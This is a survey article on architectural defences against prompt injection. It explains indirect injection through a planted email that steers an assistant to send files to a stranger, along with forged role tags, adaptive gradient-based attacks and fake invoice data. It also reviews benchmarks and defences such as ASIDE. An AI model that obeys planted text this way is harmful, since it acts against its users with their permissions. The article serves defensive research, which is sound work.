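# Architectural defences against prompt injection in frontier language models

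## What prompt injection is and where a defence can sit

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction instead of following the developer's or user's instructions. The harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that can only produce text may give a silly answer, while a model that can send mail, move money or run code may do those things for the attacker. Architectural defences aim to prevent this through the design of the system. Some change the model itself so that it handles trusted and untrusted text differently, and others change the software around it so that untrusted text can never determine which action is taken.

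### The parts of an agent

A language model continues text, which it processes as tokens, which are integers that represent words or fragments of words. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the opening of a sentence about a cat converted into six integers. The context window is the limited stretch of tokens that the model can take into account at once. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the whole conversation at every turn. Developers usually open the conversation with a system prompt, a block of text hidden from the user that describes how the model should behave and which tools it has.

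A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The software picks the call out of the model's output, runs it and adds the result to the context. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The harness is everything in the agent except the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of it. So to send an email, the model writes a request, which the harness then carries out or blocks.

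Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find the invoice in today's mail and forward it to the accountant. The model calls a tool that fetches the day's messages, and the harness adds them to the context. One message, from a stranger, contains a planted request to send the user's files to an outside address. If the model writes a tool call that does this, an unguarded harness will execute it with the user's permissions. The stranger didn't need to break into anything, because the mail system delivered the message and the assistant read it, as the user wanted.

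The context contains text that warrants very different levels of trust. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, treats the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted. It classes training data and the databases from which some agents retrieve documents as partly trusted, since most researchers assume these are clean but some attacks go through them. All the text in the context forms one sequence, with only textual markers between the parts, and an email can imitate the style of a legitimate instruction.

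In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, who tries to override the developer's system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, as in the invoice example, without using the product. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls the indirect kind agent hijacking. Indirect injection is more serious for agents because the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual.

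### The SQL analogy and its limits

Preamble privately reported the flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3 on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, instead followed an instruction inside it. A day later, Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after the much older problem of SQL injection.

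Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program inserts a visitor's input directly into the text of a command, so a visitor who types SQL into the name field can make the database run it, even to delete a whole table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately. The database engine then treats the name as a value, whatever it contains, and never as part of the command.

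SQL injection persists even though parameterised queries prevent it, and it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) dates parameterised queries in MySQL, a common database, to 2004 and blames the flaw's survival on manufacturers who do not use them. Programmers who do use them get a guarantee against SQL injection that cleaning up suspicious input has never provided. CISA and the FBI describe such cleaning as brittle and often open to bypass.

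Willison wanted the same thing for language models. A call would have one slot for instructions and another for data, and the model would treat the two differently. He did not know whether anyone could build this, and in April 2023 he added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture language models had at the time.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against relying on the analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that a database engine treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone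 with low privileges induces to use them on his behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable and says designers should plan for the residual risk or not use the model for that job. His argument concerns models as developers build them today and may not apply to a differently built network.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, but they showed that an attacker could instead leave text where a model would retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and listed data theft, fraud and self-spreading messages among the consequences.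 Their examples included assistants that read and reply to a user's email. Unlike most earlier attacks on machine learning, indirect prompt injection requires little technical skill and almost no control over the model.

### Four places for a defence

One place for a defence is in training. The developer shows the model many documents that contain instructions and rewards it for continuing with the user's task instead of following them. In the invoice example, a model trained this way is less likely to write the harmful tool call. The training leaves the network's architecture unchanged and makes the model more likely to ignore injected instructions, though the developer can only find out how much more likely by testing it.

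The developer can also change the network's architecture. A modified network can use the harness's information about which tokens came from an email, for instance by giving them a different internal representation from the tokens of the user's request. This is the defence most similar to a parameterised query. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) counts it as an advantage that the application specifies which part of the input is data, since the application's designers know more about their sources than the people who trained the model. However, this defence requires retraining the model, which a customer who only rents access to it cannot do.

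A defence in the harness is meant to work even if the planted request fools the model. For example, the harness might set the accountant as the only permitted recipient before it fetches any mail. If the model then tried to send the files to the stranger, the request would fail. David C recommends constraints of this kind, which do not depend on a language model's judgement, and repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. How finely a harness can apply such rules depends on its tools. Anthropic points out that a dedicated tool gives the harness separate arguments to inspect, such as a recipient, whereas a general command line gives it only a string of text.

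Rules also block some legitimate tasks. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the accountant's latest email requests, the email's content has to influence the action, and a harness that forbids this cannot complete the task. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. They tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors on an agent's actions, and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

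Detection, finally, looks for the attack without changing the model or its permissions. A second model or a filter reads the incoming mail, or the proposed tool call, and blocks what looks malicious. Willison (2022) objected early on, in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, that a detector made from a language model is open to the same kind of manipulation. A detector may also block innocent text, such as an article about prompt injection submitted to a translation service. Red Hat adds that developers tend to use a weaker model for the filter because it has to be fast, so an attacker can disguise a request in a way that the weak model misses and the strong one understands. Detection can therefore make a successful attack less likely, but it can't guarantee to stop one.

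Developers can combine the four. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) makes a good case for designing the harness and the model together. If the harness splits the work into narrow sub-tasks with structured inputs, the model has to resist manipulation only within those sub-tasks, which is far easier than resisting every possible string in every task.

Researchers use "architectural" to describe both the network and the harness (the system around it), which causes confusion. One Red Hat article uses both senses. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) refers to the network when it claims that perfect prevention is impossible within the current architecture. *ClawGuard* (2026) refers to the harness when it lists "architecture-level" defences. These include CaMeL, a harness design that keeps untrusted data away from decisions about what to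 do, and even a method that detects attacks by running a task twice and comparing the tool calls.

Much disagreement about whether architecture can solve prompt injection comes from confusing two kinds of defence. An in-model architectural defence changes how the network represents or processes tokens according to their source. A system-level architectural defence uses fixed rules in the harness to limit what untrusted text can cause. An impossibility proof about the network does not apply to a harness rule that blocks mail to strangers, but that rule does not stop a planted sentence from making the model misreport the sum on an invoice.

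### Measuring attacks and defences

The basic measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate means little without utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes with the defence in place. For example, an email assistant that never opens an email has an attack success rate of zero but can't do its job.

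Many researchers take both figures from *AgentDojo*, a public test bed that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with working tools and made-up data. The first version has 97 user tasks. Pairing each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. In the invoice example, forwarding the invoice would be the user task, sending the files away would be the attacker's goal, and the planted text would go into a placeholder in one of the emails. Ordinary code would then inspect the simulated mailboxes to see which messages went out. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack it too. The test bed has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to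 *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Debenedetti and colleagues report utility without any attack ("benign utility") and utility under attack, where the agent must finish the user's task with no harmful side effects. The separate figures help readers interpret a low attack success rate, which can reflect a model's incompetence rather than its resistance to injection. In their first tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection. Wang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which makes any defence that works by cutting the agent off from what it reads look better than it should.

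Results also depend on the attacker. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular model or defence and revises the attempt until it works. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports new attacks developed with the UK AI Security Institute against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had done well on AgentDojo. The attacks were developed on some of the workspace tasks and measured on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. That model is long out of date, but the gap is a reason to treat the attack success rate in any static test as a minimum.

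Attackers can also simply try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, the attack success rate at k, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, p is 1%, and the chance that an attacker who sends 15 emails gets through at least once is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. This is why Willison considers 99% no good in security, where attackers look for the remaining 1%.

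The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same p, which is rarely true of real attempts. When CAISI ran attacks for five different goals 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula with p = 57% predicts practically 100%. The average is the wrong input because the goals differ. If one of the five were impossible, repetition could not raise the average above 80%. The formula can also underestimate success if an attacker learns from each failure, because p then rises over the attempts. A long run of failures is hard to interpret for the same reason. After about 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from one test assistant, Willison (2026) noted that this was no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

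## Why a standard transformer cannot guarantee the separation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of tokens through many layers. The standard design does not record whether a token came from the developer, the user or a third party. Developers can mark the source with extra tokens and train the model to treat tokens according to those marks, but how well it does so depends on the training.

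### One word's path through the network

Suppose the word "send" appears in both the developer's system prompt and the stranger's email from the invoice example. A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a table with one row per token. Both occurrences of "send" get the same embedding because the lookup depends only on the token.

Attackers don't need unusual vocabulary either. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 ordinary user messages. Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokenizer.

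Transformers also encode each token's position. A model can learn that the system prompt usually comes first, but the position doesn't identify who wrote the token.

The layers then mix the tokens through a step called attention. Each position has a hidden state, a vector that starts as the embedding and changes from layer to layer. To update the state at position c, the network computes a weight α for every position j up to c, and adds up the states at those positions:

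new information at c = Σ α(c, j) · V · h(j)

Here h(j) is the hidden state at position j, V is a learned matrix, and the weights sum to 1. Pant and colleagues split the sum into one part over the trusted positions and another over the untrusted positions. The network applies the same matrix V to both parts and adds them into a single vector, with no label to show what came from trusted positions and what came from untrusted ones.

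After the last layer, the network uses the state at the final position to choose the next token. When the email assistant is about to fill in the recipient of a message, that state contains contributions from both the user's request and the stranger's email. Setting the attention weights on the email to zero would remove the stranger's influence, but the assistant could no longer tell the user what the email says.

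Developers try to restore the distinction with role tags, special tokens that mark a stretch of input as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool. A role tag has an embedding and goes through attention like any other token, so its authority is whatever the network has learned to give it. Pant and colleagues add that attackers can forge such markers by typing them. A harness can prevent this by inserting the real tags itself and splitting any imitation into ordinary tokens, but the authority of the real tags still depends on training.

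### Measuring separation from the outputs

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how far a model falls short. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short extra instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is the average difference between what the model does when the probe is in the data and what it does when the probe is in the instructions:

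sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions over outputs. A model that simply joined its two inputs would receive the same text both times and score 0.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the probe.

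Of the probes that the model answers when they appear in the instructions, the practical separation score is the share it does not answer when they appear in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions and 64 of those 80 in the data, its separation score is 16/80, or 20%, and its utility score is 80/100, or 80%.

They ran 9,160 such cases on nine models that are long out of date. The table gives the results for six of the models, in per cent.

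| Model | Separation, plain prompt | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, plain prompt | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | – | 83.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | – | 79.2 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 69.2 |

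With a plain prompt, the more capable models in a family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to do two things at once and so leave the probe unanswered. Further training (fine-tuning) on examples in which the right response ignores the probe raised separation above 90%, but it made most of the models much less likely to carry out a probe even when it was a legitimate instruction.

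The low scores in the plain-prompt column probably overstate the problem. The models had no dedicated input for data, so the experimenters put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3% with a prompt that explained which block to obey. That figure may be too high, since GPT-4 had helped write the test set, and the model still answered a probe against its instructions in hundreds of cases. The probes were also harmless questions that nobody revised to get past the model, so the scores are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

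A high score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model has learned to use the source of a piece of text. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a model whose score on one adversarial test rose from 10% to 90% with fine-tuning. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, they found that the model followed certain types of task as privileged instructions, whichever role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but this only removes a shortcut that somebody has noticed.

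### Role confusion inside the model

A model's outputs can't show why it obeys injected text. The model may represent the text's source correctly and obey anyway, or it may represent the text as the user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined the network's internals to distinguish these two cases in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026).

Ye and colleagues trained a linear classifier to estimate a token's role from its hidden state. For training data, they took neutral web text and wrapped identical passages in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. Only the tags differed, so the classifier could learn only how the tags affect the hidden states. In ordinary conversations, user messages both carry user tags and sound like users, so a classifier trained on them could have learned to recognise either the tags or the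 style.

They then applied the classifier to conversations in which the tags did not match the style of the text. In a short exchange about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, where the classifier gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

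User-style text inside a tool result is the case that matters for agents. Across 200 conversations and four models, such text received a 76–88% probability of being the user's, even though the tags marked it as tool output. The probability assigned to "tool" never exceeded 20%.

To connect this with attacks, they put the same harmful command into web pages with 212 different framings, some of which misstated who had written it, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Before the model generated anything, they measured how strongly it represented the command as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest. In another experiment, the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewriting it in a neutral style, with the same argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence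 that style itself contributes to the attack's success.

Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection mostly by recognising patterns learned from known attacks. If a model reliably used the source of each instruction, it could ignore any command in a web page, however the attacker phrased it. But a model that has learned to treat certain requests, such as uploading a file, as signs of an attack will miss new kinds of attack, and may also refuse when the user wants a file uploaded.

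The classifier's readings do not prove that the network loses the information in the tags. A linear classifier measures one combination of the numbers in a hidden state, and the true source might still be recoverable from another combination that style does not affect. If so, better training might teach the network to use that combination. The four models also had only 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest models may behave differently.

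### The impossibility argument

Measurements describe particular models, so the next model could always do better. Pant and colleagues, writing in June 2026, claim that no amount of training can give a guarantee. The property they want is one they call semantic-faithful control. Let C(s, u) be the probabilities of a model's control decisions, such as refusing a request, authorising a tool call or writing to memory, given trusted text s and untrusted text u. The property is:

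if u and u′ mean the same, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′), for every s

For example, an assistant's decision to forward an invoice may depend on what an email says, but it should not change because the sender used a different character encoding or added a meaningless string.

The argument begins with the problem of recovering the source. Suppose somebody sees only a hidden state and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely beforehand. The best strategy is to name whichever source produces that state more often. This strategy fails with probability

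P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, compares the hidden states that the two sources produce. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Identical distributions give an error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If TV is 0.98, the error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%. Only a TV of exactly 1 removes the error.

Even if the average error on ordinary text is 1%, an attacker can choose text whose representation falls in the overlap. Pant and colleagues therefore give a second version of the bound, in which the attacker picks the untrusted text that minimises TV. P is still not an attack success rate, because mistaking the source of a hidden state causes harm only if the model then acts on the mistake.

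The network must attend to untrusted positions to do its job, and giving them any attention weight lets their content reach the state used for the control decision. Any defence inside the network therefore has to learn to work with a mix of trusted and untrusted information. But the same message can be written in infinitely many ways, and developers can train on only finitely many of them, so good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that such a network cannot achieve perfect semantic-faithful control or perfectly prevent prompt injection.

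### Weak points and exemptions

The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and its argument does not fully support its conclusion. The overlap is certain for the raw embeddings, as with the two occurrences of "send". However, the network's output is computed from deeper states, which also reflect the tags, the position and the surrounding words. Pant and colleagues assume that these states overlap too. As support, they measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance, between system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. But this distance can be small even for two groups that do not overlap at all, and the two groups measured here differed in subject and style as well as source.

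The last step of the proof also has a gap. It concludes that a model will behave badly on an unseen phrasing because finite training cannot certify that the model will behave well on it. But a model might behave well on every phrasing even if no one can show that it does. The proof therefore supports only the weaker claim that a developer who relies on training alone can't offer a guarantee, which is still a serious problem in security.

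Semantic-faithful control is also an odd proxy for resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker phrased it, would satisfy the property, while one that failed to forward an invoice because it couldn't decode a garbled email would violate it with no attacker involved. So even a correct proof about this property would not settle whether prompt injection is preventable.

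Pant and colleagues also tried five attack techniques on two small models, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and tone of the replies, but they acknowledge that this does not violate their property. For actual violations, they rely on attacks published by others.

Pant and colleagues themselves say that a model can be good enough without being perfect. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would not meet their standard, but most businesses would be very happy with it.

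The theorem exempts three kinds of design:

- Separate encoders. One network processes the trusted instructions and another processes the untrusted content, and they interact only through a restricted interface.
- Hard attention masks. The structure of the network forbids untrusted positions from feeding into the computation that controls actions, whatever the network has learned.
- External policy engines. Software outside the transformer decides whether a tool call may go ahead, as with the fixed recipient in the invoice example.

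Pant and colleagues would also exempt a design with a source label that nobody can forge and that survives every layer. They count *ASIDE* (2025), which gives instructions and data different embeddings, as an early example. The proof does not apply to exempt designs, but they may still be vulnerable. A network with separate encoders, for example, still has to pass information from an email to the part that answers the user, and its security depends on what that information contains.

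An impossibility result also applies to some filters placed in front of the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. If the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and always gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it can't make every output safe. The safe prompts form a region whose edge is not safe, and such a wrapper must leave some point on that edge unchanged as well. However, the prompt at that point is only marginally unsafe, and the theorem assumes a continuous space of prompts, whereas real text is made of discrete tokens. The result doesn't apply to a filter that rejects some prompts.

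### Official and expert opinion

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view without a theorem. He reasons that a language model only predicts the next token, so marking the data and training models to prioritise instructions both try to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He still recommends marking data because it makes attacks harder, but he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also fears a repeat of the wave of breaches that followed when websites adopted SQL databases without protection.

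However, next-token prediction is not really the obstacle, because it describes what a model outputs. A network with separate inputs for instructions and data could also predict the next token.

The computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier are more pessimistic in tone but no more certain. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), they wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of a token. They reject the usual remedies because attackers can include the delimiters meant to separate untrusted text, claim priority in a ranking of instructions, or attack a separate model too. They also propose, without proof, a "trilemma" in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure, since checking every input takes time and limiting the model makes it less capable. Their objection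 to separate models also seems too hasty for designs such as CaMeL, where fixed rules govern what passes between the parts.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) called general safeguards impossible with today's models and the problem "unsolvable". But they also conceded that "we honestly don't know" whether a model that handles trusted commands and untrusted inputs in one channel could be immune, which seems right given the current evidence.

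Failure rates keep falling. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) quotes a test in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Schneier commented that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. A reader replied that the paper behind the claim of impossibility was about jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own safety rules. The reader granted that a single stream of tokens may always allow some confusion, but thought that "alternative architectures seem possible".

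Both may be right. A 2% rate could be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to check. But if that rate held in practice, an attacker who made 15 attempts against each of 1,000 users would succeed against about 20 of them.

### Misleading data without instructions

Perfect separation would also cause problems, because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. A programmer's agent may have to read and follow an unfamiliar service's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, argues that such agents need a fixed mechanism for deciding when a new instruction is safe to follow. Operating systems have rules of this kind for program code, but agents have no equivalent.

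The same paper points out that separation would probably not be enough even where it is wanted, since data can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice instead of forwarding it, but a stranger has emailed a convincing copy with a different account number. The assistant does what the user asked and enters the stranger's number into the payment tool. The email contains a false statement but no instruction for the model to ignore.

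Neither formal definition would catch this. The separation score depends on whether the model carries out an instruction in the data, and the fake invoice contains none. Semantic-faithful control allows the payment to differ between two emails with different account numbers, because the emails have different meanings.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that an agent can also leak private information even when every tool call matches the user's intent. For instance, the user may want to send a colleague a summary, but the summary includes a password from another file. The paper's remedy is to label sensitive data when the agent reads it and to block any call that would send it to an unauthorised destination.

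Such a label would stop the password from leaking, but the fake invoice needs a different check. The harness would have to track that the account number came from an email, and compare that number with a record of the supplier's details that the stranger could not have altered.

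## Changing the network so that it can tell data from instructions

In-model architectural defences give the network information the harness already has about where each input token came from. The simplest ones label each token's embedding, and later ones repeat the label in every layer or use it to steer attention. In all of them, the application's software assigns the labels, so an attacker cannot change a label through the wording of an email, for example.

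### A learned vector for each source

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a learned vector to each token's embedding. The vector depends on whether the token comes from system instructions, user instructions, third-party data or the model's own output. For example, if "send" has the embedding (3, 1) and the vector for third-party data is (0, −0.5), the network receives (3, 0.5) when the word comes from an email. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the method still adds few parameters. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the four vectors contain 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers in total.

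The idea comes from BERT, an earlier language model that used such vectors to mark which of two passages a token belonged to. Wu and colleagues prefer the vectors to role tags because every token carries its own vector, while a tag sits only at the edge of a passage and its influence may fade over a long document. They also worry that attackers could extract the tags and exploit them.

A pretrained network has never seen these vectors, so the developer has to fine-tune it. Wu and colleagues retrained all the weights of three open models with 8 or 13 billion parameters. They then tested four known attacks, each of which planted text in the data to make the model output a certain word. With ordinary training data, the average attack success rate on Llama-2-13B was 49% with special tokens marking the data and 34% with the added vectors. The success rate of the most successful attack fell from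 93% to 60%.

Adding attacks to the training data made a much bigger difference, cutting the average attack success rate to below 1% with either method. When the experimenters moved the planted text, the rate rose to 17% with special tokens and 10% with the vectors. The vectors therefore helped most where training had not already covered the attack. Scores for ordinary instruction following stayed within about 1.5 points in these comparisons.

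In a second set of experiments, which separated system instructions from user instructions, the vectors also made models better at resisting users who tried to override or extract the system prompt. But all the conversations had a single turn, and Wu and colleagues say their method offers only limited robustness to adaptive attacks.

### Rotating the data

*ASIDE*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaces the added vector with a rotation. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For a data token, the network takes the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair by 90°:

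(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

In two dimensions, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The dot product of the old and new vectors is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles.

The rotation preserves each vector's length and its dot product with any other rotated vector. Suppose a second word has the embedding (2, 2). Its dot product with (3, 1) is 8. After rotation, the two embeddings are (−2, 2) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still 8. So whatever the network learned in pretraining about which words are alike still holds among the data tokens.

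The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. The obvious alternative, a second embedding table for data, would double the embedding layer's parameters. Training it would also require a lot of text with every token labelled as instruction or data, and web text has no such labels. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with eight different rotations to check the choice of angle. The separation score peaked at 90° and fell on either side.

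The network still needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means. *ASIDE* reports results for six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks. This took at most three hours on eight GPUs. The control models were given the same training, with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part to obey.

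The table gives separation scores, in per cent, for four of the models. Utility here is the share of probes that a model carries out when they appear in its instructions.

| Model | Separation, control | Separation, added vector | Separation, rotation | Utility, control | Utility, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
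| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The other two models also got better at separating data from instructions but lost utility. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44 points, but its utility fell from 45% to 25%. That gain is hard to interpret because a model can look better separated if it carries out fewer probes wherever they appear. Llama 3.1 8B's utility fell from 70% to 63%. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of ordinary answers, all six models stayed within three points of their controls.

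On benchmarks that all used static attacks, prompt injection succeeded less often, but the improvement was uneven. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, web pages, tables and code, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code. On the test in which the attacker tries to elicit a certain word, it fell from 46% to 28%. Most of that drop came from three models. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from 47% to 8%, while Llama 2 7B stayed at 44%. When the attacker was the user, the success rate fell by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks and by little or nothing on two others.

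The researchers also tested whether the rotation was responsible. They trained a linear classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With the rotation, the classifier started at 100% accuracy and stayed the most accurate in later layers. With the added vector, it also started at 100% but fell to roughly the control's level. In another test, they changed only the planted probes, giving them instruction embeddings, and the model followed them nearly twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation causes the improvement.

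The added vector's poor result is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues found that it clearly helped on Llama-2-13B, where the four known attacks succeeded 34% of the time. ASIDE tested the same model against the same kinds of attack and reported success rates of 44% with the added vector, 45% for the control and 31% with the rotation. Wu and colleagues' result for the added vector is therefore close to ASIDE's result for the rotation, so the details of fine-tuning may matter about as much as the choice between the two methods.

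ASIDE has only two levels of trust. More rotations could represent more levels, but the researchers left this to future work, along with multi-turn conversations. They assume that the application's designer decides which inputs are labelled as data. For example, an email program might label every message that way.

### Repeating the signal at every layer

If the mark fades on its way through the network, one remedy is to keep renewing it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a learned vector for the token's source at the input of every layer, and once more after the last. If x is the hidden state of a token entering layer j and k is the token's source, the layer receives

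x + S(j, k)

where S(j, k) is a vector that the network has learned for that layer and source. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so three sources require 33 × 3 × 4,096 numbers, or about 0.4 million. That is 0.005% of the model.

Kariyappa and Suh compare this to positional information, which early transformers added only at the input and many later ones add in every layer. They use three labels: one for both system and user instructions, one for data and one for the model's response. Their system therefore can't rank a developer's instruction above a user's, though the design could have another label.

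Three base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained first to follow instructions, then to resist injections. The second stage used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the right answer, or preference training, which trains it to favour a right answer over a wrong one.

After this training, four known static attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with special tokens, with Wu and colleagues' added vector and with the repeated vectors, so they did not distinguish between the designs. Kariyappa and Suh then ran an adaptive attack, which uses each defended model's own gradients to search afresh for a string that makes the model obey. The table gives this attack's success rates in per cent. Without training against injections, the rates were 77.5% for the 3B model and 99.5% for the other two.

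| Model | Training | Special tokens | Vector at input | Vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Preference | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

The repeated vectors did best in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report a 1.6 to 9.2 times improvement over the next best method, although the rounded figures in the last row give a number closer to 1.4. Preference training also helped a lot. The models that had it mostly did better than the others, even though they faced 200 steps of the attack instead of 50.

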